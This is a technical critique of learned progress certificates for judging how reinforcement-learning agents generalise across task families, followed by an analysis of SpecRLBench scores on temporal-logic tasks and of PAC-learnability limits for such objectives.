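The two weights λ set how much the first and last terms count. With both weights set to 1, the badly fitted function from the table has a loss of 2.5 on its two runs. The negative value at the goal of T₁ adds 0.5. The rise from 6 to 6.5 in T₀ adds 6.5 + 0.5 − 6 = 1, and the start of T₁ adds 5.5 + 0.5 − 5 = 1. The obstacle adds nothing because neither run reaches it, but an example run that crashed there would add 0.2 for its last state. The valid certificate has a loss of zero.

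A loss of zero does not guarantee that the certificate meets the definition. Condition 4 applies to every unsafe state for every task, but each crashing run supplies just one unsafe state, the one where it first touches the obstacle. The last term also does not penalise a value of exactly 0 there, whereas the condition requires a negative value. Subramanian and colleagues do not verify the conditions between the sampled states. The last training task has no successor with example runs, so the third term does not constrain the values at the start of the first held-out task.

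### A network with memory

The certificate is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier inputs in a sequence. It has two layers of 32 units for the car and the two-link arm, and three layers of 64 units for the seven-joint arm. In tasks without obstacles, the output passes through a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so condition 1 holds automatically. Tasks with obstacles omit the ReLU because the certificate's values at unsafe states must be negative. The published tables of training settings omit the values of εᵢ and the two weights, which anyone repeating the experiment would need.

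Each training sequence joins one example run from every training task, in task order. Ten runs for each of five tasks would give 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and training uses batches of them. Subramanian and colleagues chose an LSTM because they expected it to capture how states depend on each other within and between runs.

However, memory changes what the certificate can detect. The definition describes a function of the current state and the task number, so its value stays constant while a car stands still, and condition 2 fails at every step. Its value also cannot keep falling around a closed loop. An LSTM's output can also depend on earlier states, so it may keep falling while the car is parked.

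A network could satisfy conditions 1 to 3 on all the successful example runs by starting each task at a fixed value and counting down with each step. The loss does not penalise this shortcut, and the training set contains no parked or circling cars that would expose it. One could test for it by giving the trained network a run in which the car never moves. If the value still falls, the network is at least partly measuring time instead of progress.

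### Goal with goal, or goal with start?

Subramanian and colleagues describe condition 3 as comparing the goal of one task with the start of the next, but their formula compares the goals of the two tasks, and they do not comment on the difference. The formula requires the lowest value of C(s, i) at the goal across the successful example runs for Tᵢ to be higher than the highest value of C(s, i + 1) at the goal across the successful example runs for Tᵢ₊₁.

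The formula is probably a mistake, because the third term of the loss uses the start of the next task, and so does the corresponding formula in the 2025 version. In the outline of his doctoral research, Subramanian also describes the certificate as relating the completion of one task to the start of the next.

The condition as worded and the formula are not equivalent. The badly fitted function in the table breaks the worded condition, because T₀ ends at 5 and T₁ starts at 5.5, but satisfies the formula, because T₁ ends at −0.5. The worded version is stricter when the value falls during T₁, because a value at the goal of T₀ that exceeds the value at the start of T₁ then also exceeds the value at the goal of T₁. The theorem holds for both versions, since its proof does not use condition 3, but violation counts may differ. A tester who reimplements the method should report which comparison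 the program makes.

### Crashing runs in the training set

The theorem implies that if a set of example runs has an exact certificate, every run in it is successful. The training set contains runs that hit obstacles, so it cannot have an exact certificate. Subramanian and colleagues do not mention this consequence of their definition.

Conditions 2 and 4 conflict at the last step before the collision. Condition 2 requires the next value to be non-negative because the car is still in a safe state and has not reached its goal, while Condition 4 requires it to be negative because the next state is inside the obstacle.

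The loss avoids the conflict because its second term covers only steps between two safe states, so the loss can be zero on a crashing run even though the definition cannot hold there. The definition is easy to fix by applying conditions 1 to 3 only to successful runs and using crashing runs only for condition 4, which matches the stated purpose of the two kinds of example.

The printed loss does not make that separation, and this has a practical effect. Its second term applies to every example run, so it penalises a certificate that fails to fall along a run towards an obstacle. Take a run with three safe states followed by a collision, again with ε = 0.5 and both weights equal to 1:

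| Values along the crashing run | Loss from this run |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, then −1 in the obstacle | 0 |
| 4, 4.5, 5, then −1 in the obstacle | 2 |

The values in the second row would be more useful to a tester because they rise as the car heads for the obstacle, giving two steps' warning. But training pushes the network towards the values in the first row, which look the same on the way to a crash as on the way to a goal until the last safe state.

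An agent that follows a similar path may therefore show no violation until it is one step from the collision. This weakens one of Subramanian and colleagues' main arguments for the method, which is that ordinary success counts do not identify the states and actions that caused a failure. A certificate trained with the printed loss could show a violation at the collision but not at the wrong turn that led to it. This objection does not apply if the program they ran uses the second term only for successful runs.

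The issue would matter more if certificates guided training. So far, Subramanian has used them only to assess finished policies, but he plans a training loop that uses violations to correct the rule that generates policies for new tasks. If violations appear only just before a crash, the correction might come too late in the run to address the cause of the crash.

### A limited budget for all the tasks

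If condition 3 compares each goal with the next start, as its wording requires, the values must keep falling through the whole sequence of tasks without becoming negative. Subramanian and colleagues do not discuss the limit that follows from this. Take one successful example run per task, and let Nᵢ be the number of steps in the run for Tᵢ. Within each task, the value falls by more than Nᵢεᵢ, and it falls again between tasks. For tasks T₀ to Tₘ, therefore,

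C(start of T₀, 0) > N₀ε₀ + N₁ε₁ + ... + Nₘεₘ.

The starting value of the first task is a budget that all the tasks share. If every run takes 20 steps and ε is always 0.1, each task uses at least 20 × 0.1 = 2 units. Five training tasks together need at least 10 units, and all 20 tasks in the car family together need at least 40.

The loss also requires a gap of 0.1 between neighbouring tasks, which adds 0.4 for five tasks. A network could therefore reach a loss of zero on the five training tasks by starting at 10.4 and ending T₄ at exactly 0:

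| Task | Value at the start | Value at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| T₁ | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| T₂ | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| T₃ | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| T₄ | 2.0 | 0 |

No budget remains for T₅. Condition 3 requires its starting value to be below 0, while condition 1 requires it to be at least 0. A network that started at 50 could also have zero loss on the same five tasks and leave enough budget for the other fifteen, but training on this loss doesn't favour it.

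Even a perfect agent would then cause violations on T₅, and their number would depend on how the network extrapolates. If the value jumps back up to 2 at the start and then falls as before, only condition 3 fails, once in a run of 21 states. If the value stays flat at 0, condition 2 fails at all 20 steps. If the value continues below 0, condition 1 fails at every state. A ReLU output prevents the last case, but the value can still get stuck at 0.

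The formula as printed has no such limit. If only the goal values have to be in descending order, each task can start at as high a value as it needs, and the goal values can be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, never reaching zero. Whether the number of tasks is a problem therefore depends on whether condition 3 contains a slip, as it appears to.

Under the worded version, smaller values of ε solve the problem in theory. The definition allows a different εᵢ for each task, and the 2025 proof sketch makes use of this freedom, since its sequence can fall by ever smaller amounts and stay positive forever. For example, let ε₀ = 0.1 and make each later εᵢ 10 per cent smaller than the one before. With 20 steps per task, the required falls add up to less than

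20 × 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 20,

however many tasks there are. A starting value a little above 20 is then enough for an infinite family, as long as the gaps between tasks shrink in the same way and later runs don't become much longer.

The drawback is that the network must distinguish smaller and smaller falls. The required fall per step in T₁₉ is only about 0.0135, so an error that would hardly matter in T₀ could hide progress or create a false violation.

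Using a shrinking ε for the training tasks also doesn't ensure that the network leaves part of its budget unused. T₀ to T₄ together require about 8.2 units, so a network that starts just above that can reach zero loss and leave nothing for T₅. The fifteen held-out tasks require about 9.4 more units. A tester who knows in advance how many tasks to cover could add a loss term that keeps the value at the goal of T₄ above this amount. The network would then have room to satisfy the conditions on the held-out tasks, but it would still have to learn from the first five how the value should fall in the rest.

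## Does the certificate violation rate measure generalisation?

Subramanian and colleagues claim that agents with lower certificate violation rates generalise better. They tested this by comparing each agent's rate with the number of held-out tasks it solved, and report that the two scores agree in every experiment. The evidence is good enough to treat a very high rate as a sign of failure. They also claim that certificates make evaluation more efficient and show which actions caused a failure, but they did not test either claim in their experiments.

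### Ten algorithms on the same families

The comparison covers ten learning algorithms in four groups.

| Group | Algorithms | How they deal with a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | PPO; augmented random search (ARS); ARS with rewards combined across tasks; ARS with the goal as an input | No special method, apart from the goal input in the last version |
| Inductive | PSMP; GenRL | Use the fixed change from one task to the next |
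| Meta-learning | MAML; VariBAD | Learn from several tasks how to adapt to another |
| Goal-conditioned | C-Learning; HER | Learn one policy that takes the goal as an input |

PSMP, the method of Inala and colleagues, uses programs as policies. Hindsight experience replay (HER) also learns from failed runs, by treating a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

All ten algorithms were trained on the first few tasks of each inductive family (5 for the car, 4 for the arms) and then tested on the later ones (15 for the car, 6 for the arms). The two car environments are Car, where the state is position, orientation and speed, and Car2D, where it is only position. The arms are the two-link Reacher and the seven-joint Fetch-Reach. Episodes generally last 100 steps for Fetch-Reach and 30 for the others.

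In a draft of the paper, Subramanian and colleagues plot twelve comparisons. Six use Car, with the start, the goal or both moving, each with and without an obstacle. Three use Car2D with an obstacle, two use Fetch-Reach and one uses Reacher. Each plot shows an algorithm's average violation rate over ten repetitions and the number of held-out tasks it solved. It is unclear how ten repetitions produce a single number of solved tasks. The error bars are also ambiguous, because the draft describes them as the variance in the text but as the range from lowest to highest in the captions.

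These error bars probably leave out the uncertainty in the certificate. All the algorithms share one certificate per family, which is a network fitted to example runs. Another network fitted to the same runs could extrapolate differently and change every agent's violation rate.

Some of the algorithms had little chance of success. The car's state does not include the goal's position, so if plain ARS and PPO receive only this state, they cannot distinguish tasks that differ only in where the goal is, and they drive the same way from the same start. MAML normally adapts to a new task by making a few updates to its policy, but the published settings list zero updates. That suits a zero-shot test but removes the part of MAML meant to help with new tasks.

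### Results without obstacles

The 2025 workshop version tests eight of the ten algorithms (all but MAML and HER) on families without obstacles. For the car, Subramanian and colleagues give the example of an agent that passed none of 15 held-out tasks and had a violation rate of 92.93 per cent, and another that passed all 15 and had a rate of 4.83 per cent. They also plot certificate values along individual sequences of runs. In these plots, the violation rate was 4.56 per cent for GenRL on the car, 3.57 per cent for VariBAD on Reacher and 26.81 per cent for an algorithm that struggled on Fetch-Reach. These three rates may be lower than the rates on held-out tasks alone, because the plots also include training tasks.

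The low rates are encouraging for the method. A rate below 5 per cent across 15 held-out tasks on the car suggests that the certificate did not become useless beyond the first few tasks it was fitted to, for example by getting stuck at zero. The contrast with 92.93 per cent is also evidence that the network does not merely count down with time, if both figures come from the same certificate.

However, the paper is inconsistent about what counts as passing a task. Its description of the metrics counts a task as solved if the agent reaches the goal without breaking the task's constraints, but in the results section a task passed if its run had a sufficiently low percentage of violations. Under the second definition, agents with low violation rates automatically pass more tasks, so the agreement between the two numbers is no evidence for the certificate. The 2026 version avoids this circularity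 by defining the comparison score as the number of unseen tasks that the policy solves.

### Results with obstacles

Subramanian and colleagues report that most algorithms solved few tasks and had high violation rates once there was an obstacle, with some runs above 90 per cent. Even algorithms designed to generalise struggled on Car and Fetch-Reach. Without obstacles, GenRL and VariBAD had consistently low violation rates. Plain ARS and PPO performed poorly in all the experiments.

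Results on Car2D were similarly poor, which suggests that complicated steering was not the main cause. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that obstacles are inherently difficult, even in simple environments. The order of the tasks may also be a cause. If the obstacle blocks the straight path only in later tasks, as in the invented car family, the agent gets no practice at detours during training. Testing this would require a family in which some training tasks also require a detour.

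The number of solved tasks is better evidence for the effect of obstacles than the violation rate, because the rate measures different things in runs with and without obstacles. Only runs with obstacles can violate the conditions on the sign of the certificate's value, and an extra rule about collisions applies only to those runs.

### Counting the steps after a collision

Subramanian and colleagues count every step after the first unsafe state as a violation. They also describe a run as ending as soon as it enters an unsafe state, which would leave no later steps to count. Both statements can be true only if the program records the rest of the episode's steps as violations.

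Suppose two cars drive along the same road beside a long wall, each in an episode with 30 states numbered 0 to 29. They behave identically until one turns into the wall and is inside it at state 5. The other continues along the road and makes the same mistake 20 steps later. For both cars, the certificate's value falls as it should until the last safe state, where a violation occurs because the next value is negative. The table compares these cars with one that parks and one that succeeds by taking a detour, during which the value rises on eight steps.

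| Car | Task solved? | Violation rate with the rest of the episode filled in | Violation rate if the run stops at the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the wall at state 5 | no | 25 of 30 (83%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Hits the wall at state 25 | no | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 26 (4%) |
| Parks at state 5 | no | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Reaches the goal at state 24 after a detour | yes | 8 of 25 (32%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |

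The two crashes have very different violation rates, although both cars made the same mistake. Most of the early car's violations occur while it is stuck in the wall and its actions have no effect. The score therefore mainly reflects that the car crashed and how much of the episode was left.

Stopping the count at the collision reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a longer safe drive before the single violation still lowers the rate. Stopping there also gives both crashed cars a lower rate than the car that solved the task. A network fitted to straight drives could easily produce this ranking, since a detour initially takes the car away from its goal.

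The collision rule alone rarely explains a rate above 90 per cent. In a 30-state episode with no other violations, the car would have to be in the obstacle by state 2. The agents with such high rates probably made little progress before they crashed, or the certificate extrapolated badly. The rates may also be inflated because a state that breaks two conditions can count twice, which could in principle push the rate above 100 per cent.

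### What the reported correlation supports

Subramanian and colleagues describe the correlation between violation rates and solved tasks as strong, but they do not report a coefficient. Twelve comparisons with ten algorithms each would give up to 120 pairs of scores, enough to calculate a coefficient for each family and for the whole set.

Even a coefficient near −1 would need careful interpretation, because it can arise from two widely separated groups of agents. Here are six invented agents:

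| Agent | Held-out tasks solved, out of 15 | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80% |
| B | 1 | 85% |
| C | 2 | 90% |
| D | 13 | 5% |
| E | 14 | 10% |
| F | 15 | 15% |

The correlation coefficient between violation rate and tasks solved is −0.97. The violation rate perfectly separates the three weak agents from the three strong ones, but it gets the order wrong within each group, where the agent with the most violations solved the most tasks. Including algorithms that cannot tell which task they face makes this pattern more likely, because they are easy examples of failure.

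A simpler score might separate the groups equally well. For a robot hand that has to reach a point in empty space, the distance to the goal already measures progress. A tester could count the steps on which that distance fails to shrink, without example runs or a neural network. If an obstacle is in the way, a planner could measure the distance along the shortest safe route. Subramanian and colleagues do not compare their certificate with any such score, so the results don't show what the learned function adds. The learned function could have an advantage for a car, which sometimes has to turn or back away before it can approach its goal.

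### Is it cheaper than counting solved tasks?

Subramanian and colleagues argue that counting successes requires a large number of new environments, and a calculation supports this. If the 15 held-out tasks were random draws from a large set and an agent solved all of them, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent solves at least 82 per cent of the set. With six tasks, the figure falls to 61 per cent.

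A per-state score could help because it uses more information from each run. A run of 30 steps gives one success or failure but many checks of the certificate. But the checks are not independent, since a car that heads in the wrong direction may violate the condition at every step until it turns round. We also learn little about how an agent performs on a task with a different obstacle layout from more checks on the same task. In the invented car family, an agent could have a perfect certificate score on the first three held-out tasks, where the road is clear, and fail the next five.

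The experiments do not measure whether the certificate makes evaluating agents less work. Subramanian and colleagues calculate the violation rate on the same held-out tasks as the number of tasks solved, and the certificate also requires a planner, example runs and a trained network. To show that it reduces the work, they would have to use it to rank the agents on a few held-out tasks and check that ranking against results on many more, but they report no such test.

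They also state that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed a principled way to evaluate and compare generalisation. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, published four months before their 2026 version, offers one for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It cites a 2021 bound by Kostas and colleagues, which assumes that the agent's exact performance on each sampled task is known, whereas the newer method needs only runs of the agent.

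In the newer method's example, an agent must take five steps without slipping. Each task has its own slip probability p per step, so the agent succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, or about 77 per cent when p is 5 per cent. After 1,000 runs on each of 250 tasks, the method gives a lower bound, with 99 per cent confidence, on the share of new tasks in which the agent reaches a chosen success probability. This takes 250,000 runs, far more than the certificate experiments use, but the bound directly concerns success on new tasks, whereas a certificate violation rate of 5 per cent does not imply any particular probability of success on the next task.

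### Can it show where an agent went wrong?

The stronger argument for certificates is that they can help diagnose failures. Suppose two agents fail the same task. The first turns away from the goal at step 3, and the second drives almost all the way and then circles. Counting solved tasks would not distinguish them, but a good certificate would show violations from step 3 in the first run and from the start of the circling in the second. A developer would then know to examine steering in the first agent and the final approach in the second.

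Subramanian argues that different violations can distinguish between poor progress within a task, poor transfer between task numbers and unsafe behaviour. This is plausible for progress and safety, which have their own conditions. But the violation rate combines violations of all the conditions, so two agents with the same rate may need different fixes. Reporting a separate count for each condition would show which ones each agent violates. These counts should exclude the steps after a collision, since no action taken then can have caused the failure.

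The 2025 plots mark individual violations along the runs, so they do show where the certificate detects a problem. Subramanian and colleagues do not test whether those states are where the agent made its mistake. Their environments have no randomness, which makes a test fairly easy:

1. Take a failed run and reset the simulator to each of its states in turn.
2. From each state, let the planner try to reach the goal safely in the steps that remain.
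3. Find the last state from which the planner succeeds, and compare it with the first violation.

If violations in failed runs usually begin at or before the last state from which a planner can find a way to complete the task, the certificate can warn a developer while the task is still achievable. Violations should also be rare in successful runs, because a certificate that marks nearly every state would meet the first condition without showing where a run fails. The planner may miss a route that exists, which would make the test less reliable.

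### Dependence on the example runs

Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the need for good, representative example runs limits their method where tasks vary greatly or feedback is sparse.

The 2025 experiments by Subramanian and colleagues suggest a further problem. Certificates fitted to a planner's runs typically showed more violations than those fitted to the tested algorithm's own runs. The researchers attribute this to how the agents' behaviour differed from the planner's ideal behaviour.

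That explanation means the rate partly measures how closely an agent's behaviour resembles the planner's. If the planner always passes an obstacle on the left, an agent that passes safely on the right may have a high rate. Fitting a certificate to each algorithm's own runs does not solve this, because an algorithm that behaves oddly could then have a low rate just by repeating that behaviour.

### An experiment to separate progress from failure

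The published results fit two readings of the violation rate. It may capture how well an agent's behaviour carries over to new tasks, or it may mostly record failures that a success count already shows. The 15 held-out car tasks would be enough to start separating these readings:

1. Save each algorithm's policy at five points in training. This gives 50 agents, probably including more that solve some of the held-out tasks but not all.
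2. Run every agent on all 15 tasks, ending each run at the goal, a collision or the time limit. Count each state at most once.
3. Choose three tasks at random. From those runs alone, calculate the violation rate, the number of tasks solved, the share of steps without progress along the shortest safe route, and the share of the episode left after a collision.
4. Use each score to predict how many of the other 12 tasks the agent solves. Repeat this for many choices of three tasks, keeping the agents used to fit the predictions separate from those used to check them.

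If the violation rate predicts the other results better than the simpler scores do, it contains information that they miss. If the distance score predicts them equally well, the tester does not need a learned certificate to rank these agents. If the violation rate predicts well only when steps after a collision are included, it seems to predict well because it is recording failures that have already happened.

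The agents that solve all three chosen tasks are the most informative. They have the same success count, so that count cannot predict which of them will fail elsewhere. If the agents with more violations on these successful runs fail more of the other 12 tasks, the certificate has detected a weakness before the weakness caused a failure.

The experiment should also use several certificates. Some should be fitted to the same example runs but with different random starting weights, and others to runs from a planner that prefers different routes. If the ranking of the agents changes substantially from one certificate to another, it depends too much on the certificate to be a reliable measure of the agents.

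## What can a score on these tests not show?

Success drops on SpecRLBench's longer formulas partly because they have more goals. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the drop this explains.

### How much of the drop is length?

In the letter grid, the in-distribution formulas have 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 goals, an average of 2.6, and the out-of-distribution formulas all have 5. The formulas for the floor and the arm have the same numbers of goals. If an agent reaches each goal with the same probability p, regardless of what happened at the others, its success rate is about p^2.6 on the short formulas and p^5 on the long ones. DeepLTL succeeded in 83 per cent of runs on the short letter formulas, which gives p ≈ 0.93 and a predicted success rate of 70 per cent on the long ones.

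Guo and colleagues do not make this calculation. Each cell below shows the predicted success rate on the long formulas, then the rate they measured, both in per cent.

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured floor | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 36 / 1 | 35 / 4 | 15 / 0 |
| GCRL-LTL | 59 / 66 | 73 / 63 | 82 / 82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 83 / 79 | 85 / 69 | 92 / 75 |
| DeepLTL | 70 / 70 | 72 / 71 | 96 / 95 |
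| GenZ-LTL | 96 / 94 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

Formula length alone could account for the losses of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL in all three worlds, but not for those of LTL2Action. To produce the loss seen on the letter grid, LTL2Action's success per goal would have to fall from 82 per cent on short formulas to 40 per cent on long ones. Length also does not fully explain the losses of RAD-embeddings on the floor and the arm, where it fell 16 and 17 points short, or those of GCRL-LTL on the floor.

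Many of the robots that didn't finish the long formulas may have run out of time, rather than failed because the logic was unfamiliar. The floor has the same limit of 1,000 steps for both sets of formulas, and the successful runs of RAD-embeddings on the long ones took 715 steps on average. Its share of unfinished runs rose from 2 to 16 per cent on the long formulas, and GCRL-LTL's rose from 6 to 26 per cent.

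The calculation also depends on the assumption that goals are independent. If an agent fails mainly on a few difficult layouts, extra goals lower its score less than the calculation predicts. In the extreme case, DeepLTL would always succeed on 83 per cent of the letter layouts and always fail on the rest, so its score on the long formulas would also be 83 per cent. The 13-point drop to the measured 70 per cent would then be due to unfamiliarity. The close match in the table shows that the extra goals could account for DeepLTL's whole drop, but it does not rule out other causes.

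### A matched-length control

Two of the long floor formulas extend short ones, so a tester could check for confusion without any new runs. One such pair is

- short: ¬g U ((b ∨ m) ∧ (¬g U (y ∧ F b)));
- long: ¬g U ((b ∨ m) ∧ (¬g U (y ∧ F(b ∧ (¬y U (m ∧ F b)))))).

Every run that satisfies the long formula also satisfies the short one, so a tester can score an agent's attempts at the long formula against the short one. If the extra goals lower the agent's score only by adding work, the result should be close to its score when given the short formula. A much lower result would mean that the longer formula made the agent perform worse even on the part that both tasks share. A small difference would be weak evidence of this, because an agent that plans ahead may choose a different yellow zone when it has two more goals to visit afterwards.

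A full control requires retraining agents in two groups, one on five-goal formulas with a single chain and the other on five-goal formulas with two chains, say of three goals and two. Both groups would then take both kinds of test, because two chains may be harder than one even for an agent that has practised them. All the tests would have the same number of forbidden zones per goal and the same time limit. The tests of Vaezipoor and colleagues came close to this, because the tree version of LTL2Action handled six goals in one chain far better than six goals in three chains, a difference that length cannot explain.

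The letter-grid tests with 2 to 10 goals allow an easier check. If the constant-rate assumption holds, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as goals are added. A sharp downward bend just beyond the lengths used in training would suggest that the agent had trouble reading longer formulas, as long as few runs reached the time limit.

### Five formulas and five seeds

Each published score has a ± figure that the table's caption does not define. The step counts suggest that it mostly reflects variation between formulas. If the time to finish is proportional to the number of goals, the standard deviation should be about 20 per cent of the average time for a set of formulas with 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 goals, and almost zero for a set with five goals each. GenZ-LTL's figures on the letter grid are close to these, at 6.8 ± 1.3 steps (19 per cent) for the short formulas and 13.1 ±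 0.5 (4 per cent) for the long ones.

If the ± figures describe variation across five formulas, they give a rough idea of how an agent would do on other formulas of the same kind. With five random draws from a large family, the usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average, so DeepLTL's 70 ± 8 per cent on the long letter formulas becomes an interval from 60 to 80 per cent. If the ± figures describe variation across the five training seeds instead, the calculation is the same, but the interval accounts for retraining the agent, not for testing it on new formulas.

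Some of the rankings are therefore unreliable. On the long floor formulas, DeepLTL scored 71 ± 10 and RAD-embeddings 69 ± 2, so a different five formulas could easily reverse their order. DeepLTL's lead on the arm, 95 ± 3 against 75 ± 9, is much less likely to reverse. The length calculation is uncertain for the same reason. DeepLTL scored 83 ± 7 on the short letter formulas, and across the corresponding interval the prediction for the long ones ranges from 56 to 85 per cent, so the prediction's agreement with the measured score to within a point is partly luck.

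More runs would hardly narrow these intervals. Let F be the number of formulas, S the number of seeds, R the number of runs for each combination and q the success rate. If formulas and seeds vary independently, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ_F²/F + σ_S²/S + q(1 − q)/(F·S·R),

where σ_F and σ_S are the standard deviations between formulas and between seeds. Only the last term shrinks when R grows. The table uses invented but plausible values: σ_F = 8 points, σ_S = 5 points and q = 70 per cent.

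| Formulas | Seeds | Runs for each combination | Total runs | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 2,500 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 2,500 | 2.7 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.2 |

Ten times as many runs improve the estimate by a tenth of a point, while ten times as many formulas cut the error by more than a third without any extra runs. Adding formulas takes almost no effort because a program can generate them, whereas each extra seed requires another 15 million steps of training.

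Perfect scores need the same caution. GenZ-LTL succeeded in nearly every run on all five long arm formulas. Even if those formulas had been drawn at random from the family, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence only that GenZ-LTL handles at least 55 per cent of the family this well. The published formulas look hand-picked, and if they were, no such interval strictly applies.

### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

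Larger samples would not remove every doubt, because there is no "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for infinite-horizon specifications in general. A PAC guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's chance of success is within ε of the best possible after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ, the task and the numbers of states and actions.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that this is impossible for most LTL formulas. Their argument uses two environments that look alike, each of which can be pictured as a room with two levers. Each pull of the good lever opens the way to blue with probability p, and each pull of the bad one locks the agent in permanently with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The levers swap roles in the second environment. The best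 policy in either environment pulls the good lever until it works, so it reaches blue with probability 1. But until a pull has an effect, the agent has no evidence about which lever is which, so no policy can do well in both.

After N pulls, the chance of having seen any effect is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. It follows that a learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 161 pulls for p = 0.01 and 1,609 for p = 0.001. If a lever works once in 100 million pulls, it is about 161 million, over ten times the training budget in SpecRLBench. Since the agent does not know p, no number fixed in advance is safe. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this example, and the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a near-optimal policy climbed steeply as p fell.

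They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied or violated it. "Green now and at the next step" is finitary. "Eventually blue" and "never green" are not, and neither is the magenta formula, because a robot may take any number of steps to reach magenta. The benchmark's success rate measures a different task, "satisfy the magenta formula within 1,000 steps", which is finitary because of the step limit.

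The theorem is about learning a policy, but a similar problem arises when testing a finished one on an endless task. Suppose an agent completes 500 runs of 10,000 steps each without entering green. If its risk of entering green is the same at every step, a tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that this risk is below about 6 in 10 million. These results could have come from an agent with no risk, which would avoid green forever, or from one with a risk of 1 in 10 million per step, which would be certain to enter it eventually.

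### Rewards that change the task

Most of these agents learn from discounted rewards, which can favour a quick gamble over a slow but certain success. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the transition probabilities are unknown, no choice of reward or discount factor rules out such mismatches between reward and task for "eventually reach b", even if the reward depends on the whole history of the run.

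The effect can be large at the settings that Guo and colleagues use, such as the discount factor of 0.94 on the letter grid. An agent that earns 1 for reaching its goal, with no penalty for failure, might have two routes. The direct route takes 10 steps and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, while a detour takes 25 steps and always succeeds. The direct route is worth 0.7 × 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.38 and the detour 0.94²⁵ ≈ 0.21, so training favours the direct route. The test counts only success, so the agent scores 70 per cent instead of 100. Better generalisation to new formulas would not raise this score, because the shortfall comes from the reward the agent was trained on.

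Averaging the reward per step over an endless run avoids discounting. Alur and colleagues show that this works for "eventually b" and "always b", but that no fixed, finite reward scheme of this kind works for "b again and again" in every environment. Frequent visits earn a higher average than rare ones, although the formula accepts both. The visit counts in SpecRLBench have the same flaw. Suppose one robot is certain to return to blue every 1,000 steps forever, while another returns every 10 steps in 90 per cent of runs and gets stuck at the start in the rest. Over 10,000 steps, they average 10 and 900 visits. The count therefore ranks the second robot higher, although it satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the first does so with probability 1.

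### Ways round the impossibility results

One response is to set a deadline, which makes the task finitary. Deadlines are awkward to write in plain LTL, where "stay in green for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 parts. A language for finite runs, such as SPECTRL, is more convenient.

Someone still has to choose the deadline. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) gives a rule for two-player games, which include the case of one agent with a passive opponent. If an optimal strategy reaches the goal within a known expected time L, stopping after 2(L + 1)/ε steps lowers its probability of success by at most ε/2. With L = 500 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,020 steps, ten times the limit on the coloured floor. The rule covers the worst case, so a shorter limit may be enough in a particular environment, but a tester cannot assume that.

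Another response keeps the endless task and discounts time inside the logic. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random expiry date. If "always" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of expiring at each step, a ban on green lasts about 1,000 steps on average, and a robot that first enters green at step 5,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban. The distant future then hardly matters, which helps the learner, but the task no longer requires the robot to avoid green forever, even if the user wanted that. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) extends the positive results to a broad class of objectives, roughly those whose value a program can approximate to any desired accuracy from a long enough beginning of the run.

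Knowledge of the environment also helps. If the agent with the two levers knows that p is at least 0.01, it can work out that 230 pulls give it a 90 per cent chance of seeing an effect. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, replace this knowledge with guesses. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is 0.01, the guess is low enough from stage 7 onwards. The failure probabilities of those stages add up to less than 2 per cent, and because the total is finite, only finitely many stages can fail. The 1/2ᵏ margin eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so from some stage onwards the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

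The learner cannot detect when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown probabilities. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore guarantee that learning eventually succeeds, but not when it is safe to stop. Their result also assumes a finite set of states and training on the task itself. The agents in SpecRLBench use neural networks, often in continuous environments, and are given formulas they never trained on, so none of these positive guarantees applies to them.

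### Zones, labels and small networks

Even a large and well-controlled test on the coloured floor would not show how the same agents behave elsewhere. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are abstract and their set of formulas limited. With four colours, there are only 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals that name one colour to reach and any subset of the other three to avoid. GenZ-LTL draws its training subgoals from the full set, so it has almost certainly practised every subgoal in the held-out floor formulas. Its success there shows that it can complete familiar subgoals in sequence, but does not show whether it can handle an unfamiliar one.

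The environment also places the zones at random in every episode, in both training and testing, so the scores cover new random layouts but not unusual ones, such as a floor where the only way through is a narrow gap between two forbidden zones. The simulator always correctly reports which propositions are true, so the scores don't measure how agents handle the labelling errors a real robot would face.

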